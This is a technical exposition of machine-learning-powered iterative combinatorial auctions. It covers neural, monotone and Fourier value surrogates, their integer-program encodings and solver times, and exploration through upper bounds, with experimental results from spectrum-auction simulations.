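*Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* replaced the kernels with neural networks in 2019. A network passes the bundle through several layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero:

$$\tilde v_i(x) = \varphi\big(W^{K-1}\varphi(\dots\varphi(W^{0}x + b^{0})\dots) + b^{K-1}\big), \qquad \varphi(s) = \max(0,s).$$

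The function $\varphi$ is now the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit that calculates $\max(0, x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ outputs 1 if the bundle contains all three items and 0 otherwise, so it can represent the three-licence bonus that the quadratic kernel cannot. With one such unit for every bundle, a network could represent any value function. In practice the networks had only 10 to 100 units per layer, and training had to find useful combinations from the reports.

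The experiments used 100 simulated auctions per domain. In GSVM, where the quadratic kernel has exactly the right form, the networks lost at every sample size. With 200 reports from the national bidder, their average error was 2.22 and the kernel's was 0.12. The results in LSVM were different:

| LSVM bidder | Reports | Network error | Quadratic kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 50 | 29.90 | 32.61 |
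| National | 100 | 25.62 | 27.86 |
| National | 200 | 20.58 | 25.44 |
| Regional | 50 | 16.58 | 15.30 |
| Regional | 100 | 13.74 | 14.21 |
| Regional | 200 | 11.27 | 12.67 |

The national bidder matters most here, since it wants every item and usually wins a large share of them.

But a plain network assumes very little, so it can predict that an extra licence makes a bundle less valuable, or that the empty bundle is worth something. If the network could not make such predictions, the bidder's reports would not be needed to rule them out.

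### Networks that can only go up

Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, built in the assumption that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. This is reasonable if bidders can leave unwanted items unused. Their network has the same layers, with two changes. All weights are at least zero and all biases at most zero, and the activation function has a ceiling as well as a floor:

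$$\varphi(z) = \min(1, \max(0, z)).$$

Non-negative weights make the prediction monotone, since increasing an input can never lower any later output. Zero or negative biases keep the output for the empty bundle at zero.

The ceiling is there for the sake of substitutes. With non-negative weights and an ordinary ReLU, a network can only represent convex functions, in which a second licence always adds at least as much as it would alone. The two operators who bid for British Columbia ($x_1$) and Alberta ($x_2$) show the difference. Bidder 1, with values of 80, 60 and 200 for the pair, needs only the floor:

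$$80x_1 + 60x_2 + 60\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1).$$

Bidder 2 values the licences at 100 and 130 but the pair at only 150, which takes the ceiling:

$$20x_1 + 50x_2 + 80\min(1,\,x_1+x_2).$$

Weissteiner and colleagues proved that these networks can represent every monotone value function that gives zero to the empty bundle. Sort all the bundles by value, so that $w_1 = 0$ is the value of the empty bundle $x_1$ and $w_{2^m}$ is the largest. Then write the value of any bundle $x$ as a staircase:

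$$v(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{2^m-1} (w_{l+1}-w_l)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[x \text{ is not contained in any of } x_1,\dots,x_l\big].$$

The sum grows one step at a time and stops at the first bundle in the list that contains $x$. Since $x$ contains itself, that bundle is either $x$ or a larger bundle earlier in the list, which by monotonicity must have the same value as $x$.

Two hidden layers calculate this. A unit in the first layer counts the items of $x$ that are missing from $x_j$, and the ceiling limits the count to 1, so the output is 0 if $x$ fits inside $x_j$ and 1 otherwise. Unit $l$ of the second layer adds the first $l$ of these outputs and subtracts $l-1$, which leaves 1 only if $x$ fits inside none of the first $l$ bundles. The final weights are the step heights $w_{l+1}-w_l$, which are not negative because the $w_l$ are sorted.

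The construction needs $2^m-1$ units per layer, which is too many for a real auction. The same method fits any $q$ reports from a monotone bidder exactly with only $q$ units per layer, but it can predict the values of other bundles poorly. It gives each bundle the lowest reported value among the bundles that contain it, or the highest reported value overall if no reported bundle contains it. Given reports of 4 for A, 3 for BC and 9 for AB, it would predict 3 for B, 3 for C, 9 for AC and 9 for ABC, while the true values are 2, 1, 5 and 10 respectively. Auctioneers instead train smaller networks on the reports, and experiments are needed to show how well those generalise.

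Weissteiner and colleagues compared monotone and plain networks on 30 simulated auctions per domain. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in true values that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if predicting the average value for every bundle would have been better. These are the figures for the national bidders:

| Domain | Reports | Monotone network | Plain network |
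|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 10 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| GSVM | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSVM | 50 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| LSVM | 100 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| SRVM | 50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MRVM | 10 | 0.18 | −0.56 |
| MRVM | 100 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| MRVM | 300 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The built-in assumption helps most when data are scarce relative to the difficulty of the domain, and the advantage shrinks as reports accumulate. In MRVM, ten reports are too few for either type of network. Both had an $R^2$ slightly below zero for local bidders. For national bidders, the plain network ranked bundles somewhat better, although it fit worse.

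The monotone assumption can also be wrong, for instance if a licence comes with costly obligations. For bidders whose values are only nearly monotone, Weissteiner and colleagues suggest penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them.

Monotone networks have since become the usual choice. *Prices, Bids, Values*, the hybrid design presented in 2025, trains them on answers to both value and demand queries.

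### Fourier-sparse models

Another possible assumption is that a value function is simple once it is written in the right form. Weissteiner, Wendler and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Analysis-based Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, borrowed this idea from signal processing, where a sound that looks complicated over time may consist of a few pure tones. The equivalent for bundles is the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which turns the $2^m$ values into $2^m$ coefficients, one for each bundle $y$:

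$$\phi(y) = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_x (-1)^{|x\cap y|}\,v(x), \qquad v(x) = \sum_y (-1)^{|x\cap y|}\,\phi(y).$$

Here $|x\cap y|$ is the number of items the two bundles share. A value function is Fourier-sparse if only a few of its coefficients are nonzero, and a surrogate can keep the $k$ largest and drop the rest.

In one of the paper's examples, a bidder values any single item at 1, any two at 3 and all three at 5. The coefficient for the empty bundle is 17/8, those for the single items are −7/8 each, and the other four are 1/8 each. Although no coefficient is zero, dropping the four small ones still gives predictions of −0.5, 1.25, 3 and 4.75 for zero, one, two and three items, compared with true values of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

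A GSVM bidder's values include no interactions among more than two items, so at most $1+18+153=172$ coefficients can be non-zero, and Weissteiner and colleagues recovered these bidders' values perfectly from the best 200 coefficients. LSVM bidders' values are not sparse in this sense, but the best 200 coefficients still gave a root-mean-square error of 26.2 for the national bidder, compared with 40.6 for a neural network trained on 200 random bundles.

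That comparison favors the Fourier model, because finding the best coefficients requires knowing the bidder's entire value function. When Weissteiner and colleagues used an algorithm that learns them from value queries, it needed 102,000 queries per GSVM bidder, or 39% of all bundles, to find the 90 best. In their practical version, the auctioneer trains a neural network on the bidder's reports and queries the network as often as necessary to see which coefficients are large. The auctioneer then asks the bidder a few more questions, 20 in GSVM and 10 in LSVM, and fits a sparse model with those coefficients to all the bidder's actual answers. The network is used only to select the coefficients, and in the tests its selection was almost as good as the best possible one of the same size.

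### Pooling reports across bidders

All these surrogates start from nothing for each bidder. If thirty regional operators have similar business models, the auctioneer pays thirty times to learn the same thing. Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, train the bidders' monotone networks together, minimising

$$\sum_i\sum_k L\big(\hat v_{ik}, \tilde v_i(x_{ik})\big) + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\sum_{s\in S}\lVert W^{i,s}-W^{j,s}\rVert^2 .$$

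The first part penalises errors on each bidder's reports, and the second penalises differences between two bidders' weights in a chosen set of layers $S$, either the front or rear half of the network. The remaining layers are free to differ, and each bidder also has an identifying input. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more one bidder's answers shape the predictions for another.

Maruo and Kashima report that joint training gives higher efficiency than separate networks in simulated sales of 196 items with more than 30 bidders, and in sales of 98 or 196 items with 50 similar bidders. Some real auctions are this large, and they cite American spectrum sales with over 50 bidders and 1,000 licences. With ten bidders of different kinds, as in Canada, there is much less for their models to share. Maruo and Kashima argue that the incentive properties of MLCA survive joint training, even though bidders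 then influence their rivals' models more directly.

### Training data that the auction picks itself

Statistical theory usually assumes that training examples are independent draws from one distribution. The data in these auctions violate this assumption after the initial random questions, because each new question depends on earlier answers. Brero and colleagues point out that the learning error may therefore not shrink as data accumulate.

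The prediction tests, by contrast, trained the models on random bundles. Even in a small domain with 18 items, a random bundle contains nine items on average, and fewer than 2% of all bundles contain four or fewer. In the Fourier experiments of Weissteiner and colleagues, the bundles that MLCA asked about contained around four. A surrogate can therefore have a low average error and still predict poorly for the small bundles that bidders end up winning.

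This may be why the best predictors did not make the best auctions in *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*. In GSVM, networks with a single layer of 100 units had the lowest prediction error, but they gave the lowest efficiency of the nine configurations tried in full auctions, 98.27% against 98.94% for the best. In LSVM, the networks that predicted best from 50 reports also came last of nine. The gaps are small, and the paper offers no explanation.

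An auctioneer could not run such a comparison before a real sale, because the learning error depends on true values that only the bidders know. Brero and colleagues suggest using data from earlier auctions, but bidders chose most of the bundles in that data themselves, so they are not a random sample either.

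## How is the best allocation found when values come from a model?

Once the auctioneer has trained the surrogates, it must find the allocation with the highest predicted welfare. Ten bidders can divide 98 licences in $11^{98}$ ways, counting those that leave some licences unsold, and in a sale of that size the auctioneer repeats the search about 3,500 times. Researchers therefore write each type of surrogate as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and pass it to a commercial solver. The programs reproduce the surrogates' predictions exactly, but some are too large for the solver to finish.

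### Linear and quadratic surrogates

With linear surrogates, the ML-based WDP is the integer program

$$\max_a \sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_{ij}\le 1 \ \text{ for every item } j, \qquad a_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

All the other programs keep these constraints and replace the objective. For a next-best query, the auctioneer also adds one cut for each bundle the bidder has already valued, to rule that bundle out. In a sale of items A, B and C, the cut for the bundle AB is $(1-a_A)+(1-a_B)+a_C\ge 1$. Near the end of a 500-question auction, these cuts add almost 500 constraints but no variables.

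Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, so that a bidder could receive half a licence. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its optimum is an upper bound on the true one. The solver then picks a variable, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and solves the relaxed problem again for each case. It discards any case whose bound is no better than the best whole-number allocation found so far, so tighter bounds let it discard cases sooner. With linear surrogates and no cuts, the solver does not need to branch, because giving each item to the bidder with the largest positive weight is optimal even if the auctioneer may split items.

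The quadratic kernel has one weight per item, $(1+\lambda)\sum_k\gamma_{ik}x_{ikj}$, and one per pair, $2\lambda\sum_k\gamma_{ik}x_{ikj}x_{ikj'}$, so the objective now contains products of two variables. In the three-item example, bidder 1's quadratic surrogate after three reports would contribute

$$4a_A + 2.6a_B + 0.2a_C + 2.4\,a_Aa_B + 0.2\,a_Ba_C.$$

The products make the problem harder, because the auctioneer can no longer decide about A and B separately. A sale with 98 items and 10 bidders has up to 47,530 products, one for each bidder and pair of items, though they need no extra variables. Further reports change the weights but not the size of the program.

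### Kernels as lookup tables

The exponential and Gaussian kernels would need a weight for every possible combination of items, so the auctioneer cannot multiply them out. Brero and colleagues found a way around this. The exponential kernel depends only on the number $\tau$ of items that the allocated bundle shares with a reported bundle $x_{ik}$. The auctioneer can calculate the kernel's value $\bar\kappa(\tau)$ for every possible count in advance, and the program only has to select the right entry. For this it has one yes-or-no variable $z_{ik\tau}$ per entry:

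$$\sum_\tau z_{ik\tau} = 1, \qquad \sum_{j:\,x_{ikj}=1} a_{ij} = \sum_\tau \tau\, z_{ik\tau}.$$

The objective is then the sum of $\gamma_{ik}\,\bar\kappa(\tau)\,z_{ik\tau}$ over all bidders, reports and counts, which is linear in the variables $z_{ik\tau}$. For a reported bundle AB and $\lambda=1$, $\bar\kappa(\tau)$ is 1, 2.72 and 7.39 for zero, one and two shared items, and the second constraint is $a_A+a_B = z_1+2z_2$. For the Gaussian kernel, the method is the same except that $\tau$ is the number of items in only one of the two bundles, so the left side of the second constraint becomes $\sum_{j:\,x_{ikj}=1}(1-a_{ij})+\sum_{j:\,x_{ikj}=0}a_{ij}$.

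These programs grow with the data because every report with a non-zero $\gamma_{ik}$, known as a support vector, adds its own table. The table has one more variable than the reported bundle has items under the exponential kernel, and $m+1$ variables under the Gaussian kernel. In LSVM, with 18 items and 200 random reports from each of six bidders, the tables add up to about 12,000 variables for the exponential kernel and 22,800 for the Gaussian, on top of 108 for the allocation itself.

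The tables also produce loose bounds. In the relaxed problem, a bidder who gets only item A can satisfy the constraints with $z_0=z_2=\tfrac12$. The program then uses the average of 1 and 7.39, which is 4.19, instead of the correct 2.72. If $\gamma_{ik}$ is positive, the solver will choose the higher value, and the overestimates add up across thousands of tables.

The auctioneer can shrink the program by raising the threshold $\varepsilon$, below which training ignores errors. More reports then get a weight of zero and drop out of the program, but the surrogate becomes less accurate.

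### Neurons as switches

The size of a neural network's program does not depend on the number of reports. Training fixes the network's weights before the search begins, and the only difficulty left is the kink in each neuron. In *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, each ReLU unit with input $c$ has an output $z$, a slack variable $s$ and a switch $y$ that is 0 or 1:

$$z-s=c, \qquad 0\le z\le yL, \qquad 0\le s\le(1-y)L.$$

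The constant $L$ must be at least as large as the largest value $|c|$ can take. If $y=1$, then $s=0$ and $z=c$, which requires $c \ge 0$. If $y=0$, then $z=0$ and $s=-c$, which requires $c \le 0$. In both cases $z=\max(0,c)$.

A single neuron is enough to model the operator that valued British Columbia at 80, Alberta at 60 and the pair at 200. Its input is $c=x_1+x_2-1$, and its output $z$ adds a bonus of 60 when the operator gets both provinces. The input lies between −1 and 1, so $L=1$ is enough. If the operator gets both provinces, $c=1$ forces $y=1$ and $z=1$. If it gets one, $c=0$ and $z=0$ whether $y$ is 0 or 1. If it gets none, $c=-1$ forces $y=0$, $s=1$ and $z=0$.

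The size of $L$ matters because the solver also relaxes the switch. If the operator gets only British Columbia, $y=\tfrac12$ allows $z=s=L/2$. With $L=1$, the relaxed program values the licence at 110 instead of 80, which is tolerable. With $L=5000$, the starting value in the paper, it adds a bonus of 150,000, and the bound is useless. The auctioneer can fix this with interval arithmetic, calculating layer by layer the largest and smallest input each neuron could receive. This gives each neuron its own smaller constant.

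Each bidder needs one variable per item, three per neuron and three more for the output. In the paper's best configuration for MRVM, each bidder's network had two layers of 16 neurons, so ten bidders needed 1,970 variables. The exponential kernel could need about 50,000 for the same bidders with 100 random reports from each.

Monotone networks use a unit with a ceiling as well as a floor, $\min(1,\max(0,c))$, and Weissteiner and colleagues encode it with two switches. The variable $\eta$ is the value after the floor, and $z$ is the value after the ceiling:

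$$c\le\eta\le c+yL_1, \qquad 0\le\eta\le(1-y)L_2,$$

$$\eta-\mu L_3\le z\le\eta, \qquad 1-(1-\mu)L_4\le z\le 1.$$

Here $y=1$ means that the floor applies and $\mu=1$ means that the ceiling does. Suppose an operator needs two of three frequency blocks and has no use for the third. A neuron with input $c=x_1+x_2+x_3-1$ represents this, and the smallest valid constants are $L_1=1$, $L_2=2$, $L_3=1$ and $L_4=1$. The constraints leave the following possibilities:

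| Blocks won | $c$ | $y$ | $\eta$ | $\mu$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment*, each surrogate layer has its own ceiling, which replaces the first and last 1 in the final constraint.

Weissteiner and colleagues timed the programs for both kinds of network on ten LSVM auctions, with a limit of 200 seconds per program. The monotone programs were faster, even though they have two switches per neuron instead of one, and the difference grew with the number of layers and neurons. The researchers suggest that monotone functions are more regular and that the restrictions on the weights give the solver a structure it can exploit, but they did not test this.

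Tighter constants may also help. In a monotone network, every neuron receives its largest input when the bidder gets all the items, so one calculation gives exact limits. In a plain network, interval arithmetic can overestimate them. For example, the units $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ cannot both be 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so a neuron that adds them gets a limit of 2 instead of 1. Exact limits also let the program drop some switches. A neuron whose input never exceeds 1 needs no switch for its ceiling, though Weissteiner and colleagues did not use this saving in their experiments.

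### Accuracy against solvability

Brero and colleagues tested what the difference in program size does to the results. After training surrogates with each of the four kernels on up to 200 random reports per bidder, they gave the solver one minute on eight processor cores to find the learned optimum and compared its true welfare with the best possible. The percentages therefore describe a single learned optimum, while a full auction would go on to ask more questions. The GSVM figures are averages over 50 simulated auctions; the paper does not give the number for LSVM. These are the results with 200 reports:

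| Kernel | LSVM efficiency | LSVM solve time | LSVM gap | GSVM efficiency | GSVM solve time | GSVM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.6% | under 0.01 s | 0 | 91.1% | 0.06 s | 0 |
| Quadratic | 92.6% | 0.60 s | 0 | 100.0% | 0.47 s | 0 |
| Exponential | 84.7% | 60 s | 5.31 | 98.4% | 8.86 s | 0 |
| Gaussian | 87.3% | 60 s | 3.71 | 93.7% | 53.89 s | 0.10 |

The optimality gap is the solver's upper bound minus the predicted welfare of its best allocation, divided by that predicted welfare. A gap of zero proves that the allocation is optimal for the model. A gap of 5.31 means that when time ran out, the upper bound was still 6.31 times the predicted welfare of the best allocation found. The true shortfall may be much smaller, because the bound may be far too high.

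In LSVM, the exponential kernel was the most accurate predictor but produced poor allocations. Brero and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, and they expect the more expressive kernels to overtake the quadratic one on powerful enough computers. The LSVM results cannot confirm this because the solver never finished, and a kernel with a low average error can still predict poorly for the bundles that matter.

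GSVM gives better evidence about the time limit, because there the solver could finish once $\varepsilon$ was large enough. With the exponential kernel and 200 reports, the results were:

| $\varepsilon$ | Learning error | Solve time | Gap | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 60 s | 1.05 | 92.7% |
| 1 | 6.63 | 8.86 s | 0 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 8.46 | 2.94 s | 0 | 92.2% |

Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 made the predictions a third worse but improved the allocation considerably. Raising it further made the surrogate too crude.

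Without such a threshold, more data can lower efficiency. With the Gaussian kernel at $\varepsilon=0$ in GSVM, going from 50 to 200 reports cut the learning error from 20.67 to 14.26, but efficiency fell from 89.1% to 57.9%. With the exponential kernel at $\varepsilon=0$ in MRVM, efficiency fell from 80.8% to 14.8%, below the 34.4% that Brero and colleagues measured for a random allocation. With the Gaussian kernel at $\varepsilon=0$, the solver often found no allocation within a minute.

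The case for the quadratic kernel is weaker in the preliminary results for MRVM. With 100 reports it reached 84.8%, ahead of the linear and Gaussian kernels, but with 200 reports it reached 81.8%, slightly behind the linear kernel at 82.4% and the Gaussian at 83.8%. The quadratic program took 2.36 seconds, compared with a full minute for the Gaussian.

Solve times vary widely between studies. *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* cites solve times from the 2018 forerunner of MLCA. The Gaussian and exponential programs always hit the one-hour limit, even in GSVM, and the quadratic ones took an average of 30 minutes in MRVM, or 36 hours for a whole auction. Three years later, the solver finished GSVM's exponential programs in seconds. The code and training data were different, so the two sets of times don't reliably predict how long a real sale would take.

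If the solver runs out of time, the auction is still valid, because the solver returns the best allocation it has found and the auctioneer uses it only to choose questions. The questions may be worse, though, and the auction's efficiency bound, which assumes an exact optimum, becomes weaker.

### Computing time

The plain networks of *Deep Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* kept well within their one-hour limit. The averages cover 100 auctions each in GSVM and LSVM and 50 in MRVM:

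| Domain | One program | One round of training and solving | Whole auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 15.90 s | 30.51 s | 44 min |
| LSVM | 39.75 s | 51.69 s | 65 min |
| MRVM | 3.67 s | 26.75 s | 457 min |

MRVM, the domain with the most items, had the fastest programs. Network depth seems to matter more than the number of items. In separate LSVM tests, wider layers slowed the solver slightly, and an extra layer for the national bidder slowed it a lot. LSVM's national bidder had three layers, while the networks in MRVM all had two. An MRVM auction still took nearly eight hours because it ran the procedure for 11 economies, with more rounds in each. Most of that time was spent on work other than solving the programs, presumably on training the ten networks.

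Weissteiner and colleagues ran auctions of up to 100 questions per bidder with monotone networks. They stopped the solver after 300 seconds, or earlier if it had proved that its allocation was within 1% of the optimum. With the network that lost the least welfare in each domain, an auction took about 4 minutes in GSVM, 32 minutes in LSVM and 2.6 hours in MRVM. Real auctions in GSVM and LSVM would take longer, because the simulation stopped as soon as it found the efficient allocation, which a real auctioneer could not recognise. In SRVM an auction took 20 hours, or about 80 minutes per round. Another network took under two hours there, but lost 0.67% of the best welfare instead of 0.23%.

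Testing these designs takes far more computation than running one. Brero and colleagues solved about two million integer programs for their 2021 study, so they limited each to a minute. The full auctions alone took more than 100,000 core hours, or about five days on a hundred of their eight-core machines.

An auctioneer running a single sale could give the solver more time, and Brero and colleagues suggest at least an hour. In a sale the size of Canada's, each round's 31 programs would then take an hour each, and the next-best queries would take additional time. The auctioneer would have to solve many of these programs in parallel to match the Canadian pace of about five rounds a day.

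When the auctioneer asks bidders which bundle they want at given prices, instead of how much they value a bundle, training also needs the solver. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) train monotone networks on bidders' answers to these demand queries. For each past answer, the solver runs a program to find the bundle with the highest predicted value minus price, and the training step adjusts the network if the bidder chose a different bundle. Each program covers only one bidder, but every pass through the data requires one program per answer, so with 50 answers and 100 passes, training one bidder's network once would take 5,000 programs. Soumalias and colleagues keep the programs smaller by counting interchangeable licences as copies of one item, which cuts a bidder's allocation variables in MRVM from 98 to 42.

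## When should the auction ask about unfamiliar bundles?

Even an exact solver finds only the allocation that is best according to the surrogates. MLCA asks about that allocation in every round, a greedy strategy that machine-learning researchers call exploitation. Exploration means asking about a bundle mainly because its value is hard to predict. With a few hundred questions per bidder, an auctioneer can't explore much, but without any exploration they may keep learning about one group of bundles and miss a better group.

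### How a greedy auction misses a bundle

Suppose an auctioneer is selling items A, B and C to two bidders. Bidder 2 values them at 7, 5 and 5, with no complements or substitutes, and the auctioneer has already learned this. Bidder 1 has reported 12 for A and 20 for all three items. The surrogate for bidder 1 is the minimum-norm linear regression, which splits the remaining 8 equally between B and C.

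| Bidder 1 | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Surrogate's prediction | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Highest value the reports allow | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A bound in between | 12 | 10 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The allocation with the highest predicted welfare, 22, gives A to bidder 1 and BC to bidder 2. Bidder 1 has already reported a value for A, so the auctioneer looks for the next-best bundle to ask about. Giving bidder 1 AB or AC leads to a predicted welfare of 21, followed by B or C at 16 and BC last at 15. The query for the marginal economy without bidder 2 is also about AB or AC. Bidder 1 reports a value of 16 for each, as predicted, and retraining changes nothing.

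If the query budget runs out there, the auctioneer sells the items for a welfare of 22. Giving BC to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 would yield 25, so the efficiency is 88%. With one more round, the auction would ask about BC through the marginal economy. In a sale of 98 licences, though, the bundles that look better than the right one can far outnumber the queries the budget allows.

Greedy questions can be a poor choice even when the auctioneer's beliefs are correct. Paul Tosta and colleagues tested this with price questions in a sale of one item to two bidders. The bidders' values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, and 6 and 5 with probability 40%. A price clears the market if exactly one bidder wants the item. The greedy choice is 5, the price most likely to clear at once, but if it fails, the auctioneer still has to guess between the other two cases. This takes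 1.85 rounds on average. A price of 3 is less likely to clear, but if it fails, the auctioneer knows which price to try next, because either both bidders want the item or neither does. This takes 1.65 rounds on average. All five policies that the researchers trained reached 1.65, while a Bayesian rule that knew the exact probabilities needed 1.85. A 2026 proof shows that greedy price questions can be arbitrarily slow in larger sales.

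### Upper bounds in place of predictions

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. A model supplies a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every possible input, and an acquisition function combines the two into a score that determines the next query. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* describes MLCA as a case of this in which the score is simply predicted welfare. The paper's own auction, BOCA, replaces each bidder's prediction with an upper bound $U_i$ on what the bundle might be worth:

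$$\max_{a\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_i U_i(a_i).$$

The auction can now ask about a bundle either because the surrogate predicts a high value or because the bidder's reports so far don't rule one out. If the bidder then reports a low value, the upper bound falls and the auctioneer turns to other bundles. The rest of MLCA is unchanged. It still uses marginal economies and bases the final allocation only on reported values.

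If getting more items never lowers a bidder's value, then no bundle can be worth more than a reported bundle that contains it, so the reports already imply an upper bound. The tightest such bound is the staircase function that can fit any monotone reports. To make it finite for every bundle, BOCA includes the value of all the items together in its initial questions to every bidder.

Using this bound alone leads to bad questions. In the example, the bound for B is 20, so the auctioneer would ask bidder 1 about B and leave A and C to bidder 2, for a hoped-for total of 32. The bound jumps as soon as a bundle contains one more item than a bundle the bidder has valued, and then often stays flat, so the auctioneer would keep asking about bundles with one extra item, which leave the most items for everyone else. A useful bound lies between the prediction and this maximum. With the illustrative bound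 in the last row of the table, BC leads to a total of 26 and every other option to 22 or less, so the auctioneer asks about BC.

### Training the bound

BOCA's bound builds on a method by Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2021), in *NOMU*, for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are when data are scarce and free of noise. They wanted the uncertainty to satisfy five conditions. It should never be negative, it should be zero at the training points and grow with distance from them, the distance should depend on the features that matter for prediction, and the uncertainty should vanish as data accumulate. Their network has one part for the prediction $\hat f$ and another for the raw uncertainty $\hat r$, and training minimises

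$$\sum_k\big(\hat f(x_k)-y_k\big)^2+\pi_{\text{sqr}}\sum_k \hat r(x_k)^2+\pi_{\exp}\,\frac{1}{|X|}\int_X e^{-c_{\exp}\hat r(x)}\,dx,$$

plus a penalty on large weights. No data set contains the correct uncertainty for a point, so the loss creates it from opposing forces. The integral pushes $\hat r$ up everywhere, and the sum of $\hat r(x_k)^2$ holds it near zero at the training points. The penalty on weights keeps the function smooth, so it rises gradually between them. The upper bound is the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty, after a final function has capped the uncertainty at a maximum.

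Adding the uncertainty to the prediction doesn't work as an upper bound for monotone values. In the example, bidder 1 has reported a value of 20 for all three items together, so the uncertainty about that bundle is zero. If the surrogate predicted 16 for AB with a margin of 6, the bound for AB would be 22, more than the bidder's value for all three items. *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* proves that if every possible value function is monotone, the correct upper bound must be monotone too, though the uncertainty need not be.

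BOCA therefore trains a monotone network to output the bound directly. Write $U$ for this network, $M$ for an ordinary monotone surrogate trained on the same reports, and $H$ for the highest value the reports allow. The loss is

$$\pi_{\text{sqr}}\sum_k \ell\big(U(x_k)-\hat v_k\big)+\pi_{\exp}\int g\big(-c_{\exp}(\min\{U,H\}-M)\big)\,dx$$
$$+\ \pi_{\exp}c_{\exp}\Big[\overline\pi\int \ell\big((U-H)^+\big)\,dx+\underline\pi\int \ell\big((M-U)^+\big)\,dx\Big].$$

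Here $\ell$ is a smoothed absolute error, $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $g(z)$ equals $e^z$ for negative $z$ and $1+z$ otherwise. Each term does one job:

- The sum over reports makes the bound match every value the bidder has given.
- The integral of $g$ pushes the bound upwards. The push fades as $U$ rises above $M$ and stops when $U$ reaches $H$.
- The term with $(U-H)^+$ penalises a bound above the highest possible value.
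- The term with $(M-U)^+$ penalises a bound below the prediction.

The weight $\pi_{\exp}$ controls how optimistic the auction is. When $\pi_{\exp}$ is near zero, $U$ is close to the prediction, and when it is very large relative to the penalty on weights, $U$ approaches $H$. The training program approximates the integrals with a few hundred randomly drawn artificial points, so bidders don't have to answer extra questions.

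The bound also has to fit into an integer program. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train many networks and compare their predictions, but the paper knows of no practical way to optimise over such an ensemble. In BOCA, $U$ is a single monotone network, and the program can leave $M$ out. The paper also shortens the encoding. For a neuron with input $c$ between $l$ and $u$ and a ceiling $t$, the output $z$ satisfies

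$$z\le\alpha t,\qquad z\le c-l(1-\alpha),\qquad z\ge\beta t,\qquad z\ge c+(t-u)\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0 or 1. If both are 0, the output is 0. If only $\alpha$ is 1, the output is $c$, and if both are 1, it is $t$. This takes four constraints per neuron, half as many as the earlier encoding, with the same two switches.

Other acquisition functions might choose better questions. The expected value of information, for instance, accounts for how an answer would improve the next question. The paper calls it the most appealing option in theory but identifies no feasible way to solve the resulting allocation problem.

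Apart from its treatment of uncertainty, BOCA changes how it chooses the networks' starting weights. Networks usually start training with random weights that average zero, but a monotone network's weights can't be negative. In a wide layer, many small positive weights add up until every neuron reaches its maximum output, where small changes to the weights have no effect and training stalls. BOCA draws most weights from a narrow range near zero and a few from a wider one, which keeps the sums moderate but still varied.

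### What the bound adds

To separate the two changes, the researchers also ran the auction with the new starting weights but with $M$ in place of $U$. They simulated 50 auctions in each of three domains, with 100 questions per bidder and four per round. They skipped GSVM because monotone networks already found the efficient allocation there. The table gives the average share of the best possible welfare that each version lost, with 95% confidence intervals:

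| Domain | Initial questions | With upper bound | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVM | 40 | 0.39% ± 0.30 | 0.53% ± 0.41 |
| SRVM | 40 | 0.06% ± 0.02 | 0.21% ± 0.05 |
| MRVM | 40 | 7.77% ± 0.34 | 7.51% ± 0.47 |
| LSVM | 20 | 0.16% ± 0.20 | 0.58% ± 0.38 |
| SRVM | 20 | 0.12% ± 0.09 | 0.16% ± 0.04 |
| MRVM | 20 | 7.45% ± 0.37 | 7.52% ± 0.36 |

Only the SRVM result with 40 initial questions is statistically significant. In MRVM with 40 initial questions, the version without the bound did slightly better. The paper suggests that 100 questions are too few for exploration to help in a domain this large, and that a larger question budget might show the benefit, but it did not test one.

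The figures overstate how well both versions perform, because the researchers tried four levels of optimism in each domain and reported the one that did best on the same 50 auctions. An auctioneer would have to choose the level before the sale. In SRVM with 40 initial questions, the most optimistic level lost 0.62%, ten times as much as the best level and about three times as much as the best version without a bound. In LSVM, the more optimistic levels did better.

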